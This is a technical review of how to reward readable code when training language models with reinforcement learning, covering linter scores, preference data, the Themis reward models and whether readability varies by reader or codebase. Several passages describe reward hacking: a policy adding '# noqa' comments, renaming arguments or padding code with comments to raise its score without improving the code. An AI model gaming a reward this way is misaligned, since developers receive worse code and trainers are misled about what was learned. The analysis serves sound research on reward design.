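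The two original postage programs are a harder case. The argument is named `w` in the surcharge version and `weight` in the table version, and some linter versions flag names as short as `w`. Renaming the argument would remove the finding without making the prices any easier to change. Ruff also has an optional rule against unexplained numbers in comparisons such as `w > 10`. It would report six in the surcharge version and none in the table version, so this rule does favour the program that is easier to maintain. But it flags the weight limits and not the surcharges, which a developer has to edit when a price changes. A policy could remove all six findings by naming the limits, without changing the pricing logic.

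The price list at the start of this section has a similar weakness. Replacing the bare `except` with one that catches only the error for heavy parcels satisfies the rule, but those parcels are still left out of the list without warning. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the customer expects.

Kadam's experiments suggest that removing findings can even make code worse in other respects. In one experiment, models revised their own code using an analyser's reports. At the same computing budget, this left fewer findings than sampling several programs and keeping the best one. But a language model acting as a judge rated the revised code lower for all four models tested.

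### When the findings are wrong

Analysers also make mistakes about the faults they cover. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that identified 27 patterns of false positives (findings where nothing is wrong) across three commercial analysers. It cites another in which code that people had confirmed to be insecure often passed both Bandit and CodeQL, a more thorough tool.

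A developer can dismiss a static analyser's false positive in a few seconds, but in training, the reward penalises the same harmless pattern every time it appears. These errors don't average out, so the policy learns to avoid code that was fine.

Removing a genuine finding can also break a program. Blyth and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of findings about a function that counts the rows in a database table. One finding was that the function inserted the table's name directly into a database command, which could let an attacker change the command. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder, and the researchers counted the finding as resolved. But the database, SQLite, accepts placeholders only for values, not table names, so the new command fails for every table.

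*LintEval* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of damage happens. The researchers collected 13,061 working programs in C++, Python and Java, with an average of 13 findings each, and asked models to remove the findings without changing what the programs did. GPT-5.4-mini, which removed the most, cleared 90% of the findings in the programs that still worked afterwards, but only 68% of its programs still passed their tests. When they asked it to improve the code without showing it the findings, 95% still passed, but it removed only half as many findings. A policy trained to reduce findings faces similar pressure to alter working code, so the reward needs thorough tests to catch the damage.

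A policy could also suppress the linter's warnings. Linters let developers switch off a rule for one line with a comment, for cases where the code has a good reason to break it. Adding `# noqa: F401` after the unused import in the price list stops Ruff from reporting it. If the reward counts only the remaining findings, adding this comment raises the reward as much as deleting the import. Researchers can prevent this by configuring the linter to ignore such comments, but then the reward also penalises exceptions that a reviewer would accept.

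### Choosing the rules

The choice of rules affects the reward as much as the formula does. *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,551 rules across five Python linters. About 44% of them appear in more than one linter, so a reward that adds up findings from several tools has to remove duplicates to avoid penalising the same fault twice.

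They also examined the settings of 3,094 open-source projects and found that many developers reject rules that a reward might include:

| Linter | Rule | Share of the linter's projects that switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Flake8 | No line break before an operator such as `+` | 49.1% |
| Pylint | Limit on the number of arguments | 35.2% |
| Ruff | Limit on line length | 34.5% |
| Pylint | Naming conventions | 30.1% |
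| Flake8 | No line break after an operator | 17.9% |

Two Flake8 rules contradict each other, because one flags a line break before an operator and the other flags a break after it. With both switched on, splitting a long calculation at an operator always produces a finding, so the reward discourages the policy from ever splitting one there. Robeyns and Aitchison's reward includes both limits on arguments and checks on names, although developers of about a third of the projects that use Pylint don't want them.

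Style rules can also dominate the score. They produced 67% of the findings that Deng and colleagues collected. If all 13 findings in a typical program from that collection counted as low, the formula 1/(1 + W) would give the program a score of about 0.07, and removing one finding would add only about 0.005. The formula works better with a short list of rules and fairly clean code.

Weights can reduce the influence of style, but researchers chose the published ones by judgement. Blyth and colleagues used a different set of weights to choose between revised programs. They deducted 30 points for a serious security finding and 3 for any Pylint finding, so an undefined variable carried the same penalty as a missing docstring. They describe these weights as preliminary.

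Some rules don't need a reward because an automatic tool can fix the code after the model has written it. Ruff, for example, can delete an unused import almost instantly. But in LintEval, automatic fixers removed only about a quarter of the findings, and nearly a quarter of the programs then failed their tests. Training is more useful for findings without a mechanical fix, such as the bare `except` in the price list, though a policy can also most easily satisfy the rule in these cases without solving the problem.

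## Developer preferences and the reward models trained on them

A linter can flag the argument named `w` in the surcharge program, but not that the program's prices are awkward to change. A developer comparing the two postage programs might see the problem at once without being able to write a rule for it. Researchers can collect many such judgments and train a reward model to predict them.

There is some evidence that models trained on people's preferences pick up things that rules miss. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to predict which pieces of work people had favoured in seven fields. One software task was to predict which pull requests (proposed changes to a project) the maintainers would merge. They compared a language model trained directly on the texts and outcomes with the best automatic checks and written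 criteria they could find. Across the coding tasks, those checks and criteria could not account for 8–28% of what the trained model could predict. However, the outcomes were merges, votes and awards, so the extra signal may have little to do with clarity.

### Ways to collect preferences

| Method | What researchers record | What it costs | What else affects the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one snippet | A number, such as 1 to 5 | Readers' time | How strictly each reader marks, how hard the task was |
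| Choosing between two programs | Which one a reader prefers, and sometimes how strongly | Readers' time, with twice as much code to read | Length, comments, familiar style, bugs the reader notices |
| Voting in a public arena | A visitor's choice between two models' answers | Running the site and the models | Whether the code works, how its output looks, the explanation around it |
| Edits to accepted suggestions | What a developer changes after accepting the code | Logging, and permission to collect private code | Bugs, project conventions, changes of plan |
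| Merged commits and review comments | The old and new versions, with a message or comment | Filtering millions of changes | Bug fixes, new features, trust in the author |

Buse and Weimer and their successors built readability models from ratings of single snippets. Readers can use the rating scale differently, and a low rating may reflect a hard task rather than unclear code. Asking readers to choose between two programs for the same task avoids both problems. It also matches GRPO, which compares outputs for the same prompt.

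Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) hired 73 people with computer science degrees and a software background to compare 2,944 pairs of Python snippets in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*. The snippets in each pair differed in how many comments they had, how much they split the code into functions, how well they scored on a readability formula, or how fast their running time and memory use grew with input size. Three people judged each pair on a six-point scale with no neutral option.

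On average, two people judging the same pair were 1.74 points apart, compared with 1.94 if they had each picked one of the six options at random. The average difference was 1.49 for readability and 1.93 for comments, which is almost the same as chance. Some raters may have had firm but opposite tastes in comments, but even then there would be little shared preference for a reward model to learn from those ratings.

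Raters also saw a note describing how the snippets differed, for example that one used minimal commenting and the other extensive commenting, so some may have judged the description instead of the code. Robeyns and Aitchison's raters got no such hint, but they compared only 159 pairs.

Mokhova and colleagues needed about 8,800 judgments. At three judgments per pair, a set of 350,000 pairs would require more than a million. To avoid collecting so many human judgments, some researchers have a language model choose, as in the CodeUltraFeedback dataset, and others look for preferences that people have already expressed for purposes other than research.

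Public arenas are one source of preference data. A visitor enters a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *BigCodeArena* (2025) runs the generated code to make these votes more reliable. This helps voters spot broken programs, but it probably also draws their attention to the output, so that a visitor who asks for a game will vote for the one that plays better, regardless of how readable its code is.

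Code editors are another source of preference data. Suppose a developer accepts the surcharge program as a suggestion and rewrites it as a table ten minutes later. A log of the edit gives a preference pair from someone who had a reason to care about the code. If the developer leaves the suggestion unchanged, the log is hard to interpret, because the code may be clear or the developer may not have read it.

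Review comments show why code was changed. If a reviewer asks the author to replace unexplained numbers with named constants and the author does so, researchers can pair the original code with the revision. But reviewers also ask for bug fixes, and an author may make several changes at once.

### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, most researchers use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each program has a positive strength s, and that readers prefer program A to program B with odds of s(A) to s(B):

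P(A preferred to B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A neural network can more easily produce a score r that may be positive or negative, so the strength is set to e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) then gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = r(A) − r(B)

A gap of 0 predicts an even split, and a gap of 1.0 predicts that 73% of readers will prefer A.

Training adjusts the network so that it gives the highest possible probability to the choices readers actually made. The probability of all the choices together is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the goal into something to minimise. Each choice therefore contributes

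loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) = ln(1 + e^(−gap))

| Gap in favour of the chosen program | Predicted preference | Loss | Pressure to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which equals 1 minus the predicted preference. The network learns most from choices it got wrong and little from those it already predicts confidently.

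Suppose ten developers compare the postage programs, and seven prefer the table version. Each of those seven choices widens the gap, and each of the other three narrows it. With 70 per cent agreement, the gap stops moving at ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. At that point, the seven choices push with a force of 0.30 each and the other three with 0.70 each, so both sides total 2.1.

This balance depends on keeping the minority's choices in the dataset. If the dataset records only that the table version won, every training update from this pair favors that version, and the network learns to predict the preference as confidently as if all ten developers had agreed.

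With only two programs in a group, GRPO's scaling would discard the difference in any case.

### How Themis finds preferences in commits

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) is the largest open attempt to train reward models for code. It introduces a dataset of about 354,000 preference pairs in eight languages (C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby), covering five criteria: correctness, running time, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability, which it treats as a single criterion.

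Many of the pairs come from commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history:

1. The researchers collected about 28 million commits from openly licensed GitHub projects, each changing a single file.
2. Language models suggested search terms for each criterion. Those for readability and maintainability include "clean up", "dead code", "readable" and "reduce nest". The researchers trained a small classifier for each criterion on the matching commits, then used it to find more.
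3. They kept commits that belonged to a merged pull request and that nobody had reverted, from projects with at least 15 stars, 5 contributors and 10 reported issues.
4. Several language models read both versions of each file and scored from 1 to 5 how far the change improved the criterion. The researchers dropped changes with a mixed or unclear purpose.
5. A language model wrote a request that either version could plausibly answer. The new version became the preferred program and the old one the rejected program.

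Only 126,586 of the pairs, just over a third, come from commits. Another 77,153 come from a code-search dataset and pair a suitable result with one that almost fits. In 54,969 more, a language model inserted bugs into a good answer. Most of the remaining pairs concern security, speed or memory, so the readability examples seem to come almost entirely from the commits, which also cover the other four criteria.

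The reward models are versions of Qwen3, an open language model, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Paul and colleagues first trained them on about 110,000 general preferences, including some arena votes, and then on the code pairs. They used the Bradley-Terry loss with two additions, one to keep the network able to generate the preferred program and one to keep the two scores in a pair centred near zero. For most pairs, the prompt names the criterion the model should apply.

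### Does a merged commit show that the new version is clearer?

A merge shows that a maintainer preferred the project with the change to the project without it. The reason could be a bug fix, a new feature or trust in the author.

Spangher and colleagues list the strongest predictors of a merge. The automatic checks are whether the patch applies and the tests run, whether it breaks any passing test, and whether it makes a failing test pass. The written criteria are whether the message explains what changed and why, is clearly structured, and links to the relevant issue, and whether the change has a single purpose. None of these measures how clear the resulting code is. The study compared merged changes with rejected ones, not old versions with new ones, but it suggests that clarity rarely decides a merge.

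The evidence for the readability labels therefore comes mostly from the filters. The commit has to resemble others whose messages mention cleaning up, and the language models have to agree that it improves the code. The grading prompt includes an instruction to check the message against the code. But no developer compared the two versions for the dataset, so the label partly reflects language models' judgments of a change that a person made.

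Suppose a developer replaces the table of price bands with surcharges and describes the commit as "simplify pricing". The new program is shorter in places and has no loop. If a colleague merges it and the language models accept the description, the dataset will record the surcharge program as more maintainable.

Some of the search terms, such as "unused variable" and "pep8" (Python's style guide), describe faults that linters already find. Training on pairs found this way would teach the reward model to approximate a linter. Terms such as "descriptive nam" and "separation" are more valuable because they point to changes that no linter can judge.

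The commits have one advantage over paid ratings, because a person who cleans up a file in a working project often has to maintain it afterwards, whereas a paid rater sees a snippet once. All the training commits date from before March 2019, so people wrote practically all of the code. This makes the preferences more authentic, but it also means the commits contain no examples of the patterns typical of code written by current models.

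### How accurate the reward models are

Paul and colleagues tested their reward models and dozens of existing ones on about 8,900 further pairs. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model scores the preferred program higher, so guessing would get 50%. About 1,500 pairs test readability and maintainability. Of these, 1,371 come from the project's own commit pipeline, but from later dates and different repositories than the training data. The other 128 come from NoFunEval, another team's benchmark, and are fixes for Python maintainability problems that the analyser CodeQL can detect.

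| Reward model | Correctness | Readability and maintainability | Own commit pairs only | NoFunEval pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, 32B | 94.3% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 59.4% |
| Themis, 8B | 91.8% | 86.1% | 88.4% | 60.9% |
| Themis, 0.6B | 77.0% | 78.8% | 80.0% | 65.6% |
| Athene, 70B | 87.7% | 75.5% | 77.5% | 53.9% |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 87.3% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 54.7% |
| Nemotron, 70B | 88.8% | 65.8% | 67.2% | 50.8% |
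| AceCodeRM, 32B | 73.7% | 46.4% | 47.9% | 29.7% |

Existing reward models were much better at judging correctness than readability. Athene was the most accurate of them on readability, at about 75%. AceCodeRM, a code model trained on correctness, scored the unfixed program higher in 70% of the NoFunEval pairs. The Themis models did far better overall, and even the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, beat Athene on readability.

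Most of that lead comes from pairs made by the same pipeline as the training data. On the NoFunEval pairs, the largest Themis model was right 76 times out of 128, or 59%. The margin of error is about 8 or 9 percentage points, so its true accuracy could be only slightly better than chance. Larger Themis models did no better than smaller ones on these pairs, although accuracy rose steadily with size on the project's own pairs.

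There are two plausible explanations. The NoFunEval fixes may be unusually subtle, since the existing models also did badly on them. Or the Themis models may have learned what this pipeline selects, such as the kind of tidying that language models easily recognise as an improvement. An accuracy of 90% is surprisingly high for a quality on which readers disagree so much, and the filters probably removed many of the hard cases. New pairs chosen blind by developers would help settle the question. It would also help to know how often a rule such as "pick the shorter version" gives the same answer.

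### Whether the criteria interfere with each other

Training one network on five criteria could make it worse at each of them. A faster program is sometimes harder to read, for example. Paul and colleagues tested this by training the 8-billion-parameter model in several ways:

| Training | Correctness | Readability and maintainability |
|---|---|---|
| All five criteria, with prompts naming the criterion | 91.8% | 86.1% |
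| All five criteria, with no criterion in the prompt | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| Correctness pairs only | 90.3% | 62.3% |
| Readability and maintainability pairs only | 76.6% | 71.1% |
| Five single-criterion models merged into one | 83.6% | 62.4% |

The model trained on all the criteria did best on each one, including readability, where it beat the model trained only on readability by 15 percentage points. The researchers conclude that training on one criterion improves performance on the others. That may be right, but the readability-only model was also trained on far fewer pairs, which may explain some of the gap. Comparing models trained on equal numbers of pairs would separate the two effects.

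Naming the criterion in the prompt raised accuracy on readability by 4 points. Most of that gain disappeared when the scoring prompt listed all five criteria, which left accuracy at 82.5%. When the model is used as a quality reward, the prompt should therefore name only readability.

The specialist scored 76.6% on correctness, so it often distinguished working programs from faulty ones even though it had trained only on readability pairs in this stage. Paul and colleagues note that improvements to other qualities frequently coincide with functional changes. The earlier training on general preferences may also have contributed. In either case, a high readability score may partly mean that the code looks correct. That would do little harm when only one of two programs works, but it would add noise to the choice when both do.

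### Tests with misleading code

A reward model used in reinforcement learning has to avoid rewarding code that only looks good. Paul and colleagues tested this with pairs of correct and incorrect programs, altered with tricks known to fool automated judges. The largest Themis model chose the correct program in 81–83% of pairs, depending on the language, and the 8-billion-parameter version did so in 72–75%. The smallest model scored 50–53%, close to chance.

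The models also ranked 40 solutions to each of a set of contest problems. The largest model placed correct solutions in its top ten about 98% of the time, but its ranking correlated only moderately, at about 0.5, with the programs' test results.

Both tests concern correctness, so they don't show how easily code can get an undeservedly high readability score. A suitable test would start with the surcharge program and add superficial signs of care, such as a long docstring, a comment on every line or a note that the code is easy to maintain. These additions wouldn't make the prices easier to change, so they shouldn't raise the score.

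Reward models trained on developer preferences may favor longer code. Kadam cites work by Singhal and colleagues on training chat models with human preferences, which found that most of the improvement in reward came from longer responses. They traced this to the reward models. In code, comments and docstrings are an easy way to add length. *RM-OPD* (2026) trains reward models that write out their judgments, and its prompt instructs them not to accept a comment, a name or a claim of robustness as evidence, and not to reward extra lines.

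### Preference models as rewards in reinforcement learning

Researchers have already trained policies with reward models of this kind, but for correctness. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first trained a model using tests as the reward and collected the programs it wrote during training. They paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one, and trained a reward model on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. This reward model then replaced the tests in a new GRPO run. They gave code that didn't parse a reward of 0 and transformed the other scores so that they were always above 0.

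The new reward worked slightly better than the tests. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the average share of correct solutions on four benchmarks was 38.6%, compared with 37.0% for a policy trained on tests and 25.0% before training. Two existing reward models did worse than the tests. Paul and colleagues evaluated the same three reward models, so it is possible to compare their accuracy with how useful they were in training:

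| Reward model | Accuracy on correctness pairs | Accuracy on misleading Python pairs | Correct solutions after training with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler, 8B | 87.4% | 75.4% | 38.6% |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 82.5% | 63.0% | 33.2% |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 87.3% | 57.7% | 29.3% |

CodeScaler and Skywork were equally accurate on ordinary pairs, but the policy trained with Skywork solved far fewer problems. Ranking the three reward models by accuracy on misleading pairs gave the same order as ranking them by training results. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and Zhu and colleagues also credit their checks for valid code. Still, the comparison is a reason not to choose a readability reward by its accuracy on ordinary pairs, which is the only accuracy Themis reports for readability.

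Tests exposed the weakness of the Skywork reward because they measured correctness independently of the score used in training. Readability has no equivalent automatic check. If a policy learned to raise its score without writing more readable code, someone would have to read or modify the programs to discover the problem.

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* presents training a reward model on human preference pairs, then using it for reinforcement learning, as a way to get more readable and idiomatic code. But no published study seems to have done this for readability and then checked the result independently. Paul and colleagues recommend their models for such training but didn't train a policy with them.

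The closest work is *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026). Its method, Gagar, ranks the solutions to a task by quality and shifts credit from the weaker passing solutions to the better ones. The ranking comes from an AI agent that grades the code, not from a model trained on developers' choices. The evaluation compares passing solutions against a rubric without revealing which policy wrote them.

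## Whether readability is the same for every reader and codebase

A reward model such as Themis gives a program the same readability score regardless of who will read it or which project it will join. This makes sense if some properties help nearly all readers, because individual tastes then cancel out over many judgments and the reward is right on average. The opposing view is that readability depends on the reader and the surrounding project as well as the code. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally et al., 2026) argues for this view of understandability and counts language models among the readers.

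Whether readability is the same for every reader and codebase affects how researchers should treat disagreement between raters. Averaging removes errors from careless ratings, but when raters have firm, opposite tastes or work on projects with opposite conventions, it produces a standard that none of them holds.

### Evidence for a common standard

Experienced developers can agree closely about which code is hard to understand. For *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) asked five senior engineers to rank eight Java methods, each about 20 lines long, from easiest to hardest. The engineers first ranked them alone, then read one another's anonymous reasons, and finally discussed their differences. Concordance measures how closely the rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

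| Round | Concordance | Pairs all five ordered the same way | Pairs some ordered in opposite ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.74 | 13 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| After reading others' reasons | 0.85 | 17 of 28 | 10 of 28 |
| After discussion | 0.93 | 21 of 28 | 4 of 28 |

Discussion can create agreement as well as reveal it, so the first round is the fairest test of a shared standard, though 0.74 is still high.

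The researchers then gave the same methods to 44 students. The students' difficulty ratings matched the engineers' ranking only weakly, but the time they took to work out each method's output matched it well. This result is tentative because it rests on only eight methods, but it suggests that novices and experts struggle with much the same code and that ratings are a poor measure of that difficulty.

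However, the eight methods did different things. All the engineers ranked the method that checks a project name first or joint first, and the one that computes an angle from two coordinates last or near last. Arvan and colleagues had also given every method the same formatting and removed helpful comments. The engineers therefore agreed about which problems are hard to follow when much of the style is the same, whereas a reward in GRPO has to compare different styles of code for the same problem.

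Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability*, had ten Java developers at the software company JetBrains rate the same 30 AI-written programs. The developers' agreement on overall readability was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was about as high on code structure (0.81), nesting (0.80) and whether the code's goal was clear (0.79), but lower on naming (0.67) and the use of familiar patterns (0.53).

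Agreement was 0.78 among the ten developers in the JetBrains study, but only 0.14 in the earlier survey of 390 programmers by Sergeyuk and colleagues. The real difference may be smaller, because the studies used different statistics and most people in the survey rated only a few of the programs. The 0.78 could also be the reliability of the ten raters' average score rather than of one rater's scores. In that case, agreement between two individual developers would be only about 0.26.

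The ten developers had all worked on a shared codebase, which the researchers give as one reason for the higher agreement. They suggest that aligning a model with developers' idea of readability may be possible only within one company or a group with similar views. So the best evidence for a common standard is also consistent with each project having its own.

### Evidence that readers and projects differ

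Novices and experts may want different things from code because they read it differently. According to the research that Arvan and colleagues review, novices tend to read a program from top to bottom, while experts jump to the parts that matter for its purpose. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that novices benefit from more explanatory comments and experienced programmers prefer fewer, but treats this as a hypothesis to test.

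Rong and colleagues looked for such differences in Scalabrino's comprehension data, which cover 63 students and professionals. They had nine language models summarise the same snippets and used the quality of each summary to judge whether the model had understood the code. They tested how well these judgements predicted whether a human reader had answered at least half the comprehension questions correctly. GPT-4o scored 59% for undergraduates and 86% for professionals on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The researchers conclude that the models' understanding of code is closest to that of professionals.

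The numbers don't support much of that conclusion. By this measure GPT-4o understood every snippet, so it predicted that every reader would too. Four other models did the same and got exactly the same two scores. For a model that always predicts success, the score is

2p / (1 + p)

where p is the share of cases in which the readers succeeded. Working backwards, undergraduates succeeded in about 42% of cases and professionals in about 76%. The scores therefore show that professionals understood more code, but not that different code suits each group. When Rong and colleagues varied the threshold for understanding, some models did separate the snippets professionals understood from those they didn't, though usually only modestly.

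The data also show that in 19% of cases, undergraduates said they understood a snippet but answered at most one of three questions correctly. This is a reason to be cautious about asking novices for preferences.

Experience doesn't explain most of the disagreement, though. When Sergeyuk and colleagues divided their 390 programmers by experience, agreement was 0.04 among beginners, 0.10 among intermediate developers and 0.16 among advanced ones. The ten JetBrains developers agreed far more, although their experience ranged from one or two years to more than ten. Unless that gap comes mainly from the different statistics used to measure agreement, sharing a codebase matters more than having similar experience.

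Mokhova and colleagues surveyed 25 software engineers about the four axes in their preference study: comments, splitting code into functions, efficiency and readability. On average, the engineers agreed that company or project requirements influence all four.

Maintainability can depend on the project too. The table version of the postage program was easier to update when the carrier raised the price of one band. If the carrier instead added a euro to the price of every parcel above 2 kg, the table version would need two edits, from 8 to 9 and from 14 to 15. The surcharge version would also need two, one in each function, though it would need only one if it calculated the return price by doubling, as the table version does. Which design is easier to maintain depends on how the carrier usually changes its prices, which the code alone doesn't show.

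### What pooling does to opposite preferences

Suppose 60% of developers prefer style A, with few comments, and choose it four times in five. The other 40% prefer style B, with a comment on every step, just as strongly. The share of all choices that go to A is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section would learn these score gaps:

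| Whose choices it learns from | Share choosing A | Score gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| The 60% who prefer A | 80% | 1.39 |
| The 40% who prefer B | 20% | −1.39 |
| Everyone | 56% | 0.24 |

The pooled scores are close, although hardly any of these developers think the two styles are equally good. If the programs in a GRPO group also differ in other ways, those differences can easily outweigh a gap of 0.24, and the policy learns little about comments. If they differ only in style, GRPO's scaling discards the size of the gap, and the policy moves towards A as if everyone preferred it. Once the policy always writes A, the first group of developers will prefer its style to the alternative 80% of the time and the second only 20%. A policy given the reader's group could reach 80% with both.

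The pooled figure would be the same if every developer were nearly indifferent and chose A 56% of the time. Distinguishing the two situations takes at least two choices per person. If developers had firm and opposite tastes, each one's answers to two similar comparisons would match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If they were nearly indifferent, the answers would match 51% of the time. Mokhova and colleagues' data could be used for this kind of test, because each person judged roughly 90 or 180 pairs.

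### Predicting one developer's ratings

If developers' tastes are stable, a model given a developer's earlier ratings should predict the next one better than a general model can. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Buse and Weimer's ratings of short snippets and Scalabrino's ratings of whole methods, each of which had been used to build a general readability model. The study grouped the five-point ratings into unreadable (1 or 2), neutral (3) and readable (4 or 5).

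The researchers first worked out how well any general model could predict individual developers' ratings. An ideal one would always give the label that most developers chose for a snippet, but it would match individual ratings only 64% of the time for the methods and 47% for the short snippets. One snippet got the top rating from some people and the lowest from others. The researchers suggest that some liked its brevity while others disliked its missing indentation and vague names.

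For the personalised version, they gave GPT-4o three of a developer's own ratings and asked it to predict the rest. The three examples were the snippets that other developers disagreed about most. The comparison was the Scalabrino model, retrained on everyone else's ratings. On a combined score from 0 to 1 that weights the three labels equally, the results were:

| Ratings | General model | GPT-4o with three personal examples |
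|---|---|---|
| 200 methods, nine raters | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 100 short snippets, 120 raters | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Personal examples therefore didn't beat the general model. It made little difference whether the three examples were chosen at random or to cover all three labels. The gap was widest in detecting unreadable code, which matters most in practice. Among the short snippets, the general model identified 54% of those a developer had rated unreadable, compared with 19% for GPT-4o.

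This is a flawed test of whether personal tastes exist, because the general model had learned from hundreds or thousands of other people's ratings, while GPT-4o had only three examples and no wider training on these ratings. The researchers chose three because they thought developers would be unwilling to provide many more. But each of Buse and Weimer's raters had rated 100 snippets, so a fairer test could train on half of a person's ratings and test on the other half. Adjusting the general model for each developer would also be fairer.

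Inconsistent ratings may have been another obstacle. Vitale and colleagues took 384 pairs of ratings from each set, each pair by a single developer, and looked for anything in the code that could explain them. They found no explanation for 32% of the pairs of short snippets and 23% of the pairs of methods. Some of these contradictions may be small. In their example, a developer rated one snippet neutral and a similar one readable, which could mean a 3 and a 4. Still, such noise limits how well any personalised model can perform, and it harms a general model less because averaging removes much of it.

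### Whose preferences language models have

Using a language model in place of developers doesn't avoid the problem, because its choices may not reflect any stable preference. Mokhova and colleagues asked 13 models to choose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between two programs that matched those descriptions. GPT-5 mini chose the program that fitted its stated preference only 25% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 27%, and Gemini 3 Flash 35%. Guessing would give about 50%. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, appeared consistent at 90%, but it was choosing by position, and its choice changed every time the researchers swapped the order of the options.

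The researchers then had five of the models rate all the pairs on the same six-point scale that the 73 human raters had used. GPT-5 mini spread its ratings over the scale much as people did, but its ratings of individual pairs differed from the average human rating by 1.85 points. Qwen3-Coder was closer, at 1.25 points, but its ratings of the readability pairs had almost no correlation with people's (0.02). A model can stay close to the average by giving most pairs a similar rating. Claude's ratings had the highest correlation with people's, at 0.45 overall and 0.32 for readability.

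(These figures aren't comparable with the 1.74 points between two human raters, because a distance from an average tends to be smaller.)

Some disagreements came from information missing from the question. For a greatest-common-divisor function, one developer slightly preferred the faster version because the other would be slow on large inputs. GPT-5 mini strongly preferred the simpler version because it assumed small or moderate inputs. Either choice could be right, depending on where the function will run. Mokhova and colleagues warn that such hidden context can mislead preference learning.

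### Scoring code against its repository

A general reward for structure and nesting is reasonable, since the JetBrains developers mostly agreed about them. Comments are a worse target, because the raters in Mokhova and colleagues' study agreed on them barely more than expected by chance.

One way to handle the rest is to reward code for resembling the code around it. Vitale and colleagues cite Naturalize, a 2014 system by Allamanis and colleagues that used a statistical language model to learn a codebase's conventions and suggest matching names and formatting with high accuracy. A similar model could reward new code according to how probable its tokens are given the rest of the repository. The policy would have to train on tasks inside real repositories, because a standalone programming problem has no surrounding code to match.

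Newer work turns a repository's conventions into automated checks. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) extracts norms from documentation, configuration, code and tests. The norms fall into 11 categories, including style and typing, and are checked separately from correctness on 121 tasks. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) also turns project rules into code, and labels each check as exact or approximate. Two raters reviewed whether the checks matched their rules, looking for faults such as ignoring an exception that the rule allows. Checks used as a reward would need the same review, because a model trained on them would learn to satisfy the faulty ones too.

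For conventions that are hard to check automatically, *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) uses a language model to explore the repository, including its coding style, and write a rubric for the task. A judge then grades the change using only the task, the change and the rubric. This takes less compute than having the judge explore the repository each time, but the judge can't check for a convention that the rubric leaves out.

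All three are evaluation methods, and they don't show what happens when a policy trains on the scores. The main drawback is still easy to predict, because a repository-relative reward preserves a codebase's bad habits as well as its good ones. If a shipping company has written all its pricing as sums of surcharges, the reward will favour the surcharge program over the table, even if the company's developers regularly make mistakes when prices change. The reward is also of little use to a new project.

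### Giving the reward model a style guide

A project can also state its preferences, as many already do for coding assistants. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of the instruction files that developers write for the Cursor code editor, found rules on formatting, naming and comments. Many of them refer to published guides such as Google's or PEP 8. The same text could go into a reward model's prompt. Naming the criterion in the prompt made the Themis model about 4 percentage points more accurate on readability. This is mildly encouraging, but a criterion is much simpler than a style guide.

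The reward model would need training data in which the correct label depends on the style guide. Researchers could show it the same two programs with opposite guides and reverse the label, so that it can't succeed by learning which style is more popular. There seems to be no published test of this.

A style guide also leaves out most of what makes code easy to change. It may limit lines to 100 characters and require docstrings, but it is unlikely to specify whether a program should store prices in a table. A reward model that concentrates on the written rules does the same job as a linter with more compute.

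### Separate reward models for groups

In the example with two styles, separate reward models would each learn a gap of 1.39 in the right direction. But there seems to be no published evidence that separate models work for groups of developers. Using them also divides the training data, and someone has to decide which group each reader belongs to. Code often has readers from several groups, such as the senior developer who reviews it and the new employee who later fixes it.

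The evidence on agreement suggests grouping people by company or codebase instead of by experience. Each company would then have to collect its own comparisons, which a large company might be able to afford.

Asking a language model to imitate a group doesn't seem to work, though it would be cheaper. When Rong and colleagues told their models to act as undergraduates, master's students, doctoral students or senior engineers, the match with each group mostly stayed the same and sometimes got worse.

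### Leaving style to instructions

The last option is to reward only widely shared preferences in training and let developers specify the rest when they use the model. This needs no new reward model, and a team can change its preferences without retraining the model.

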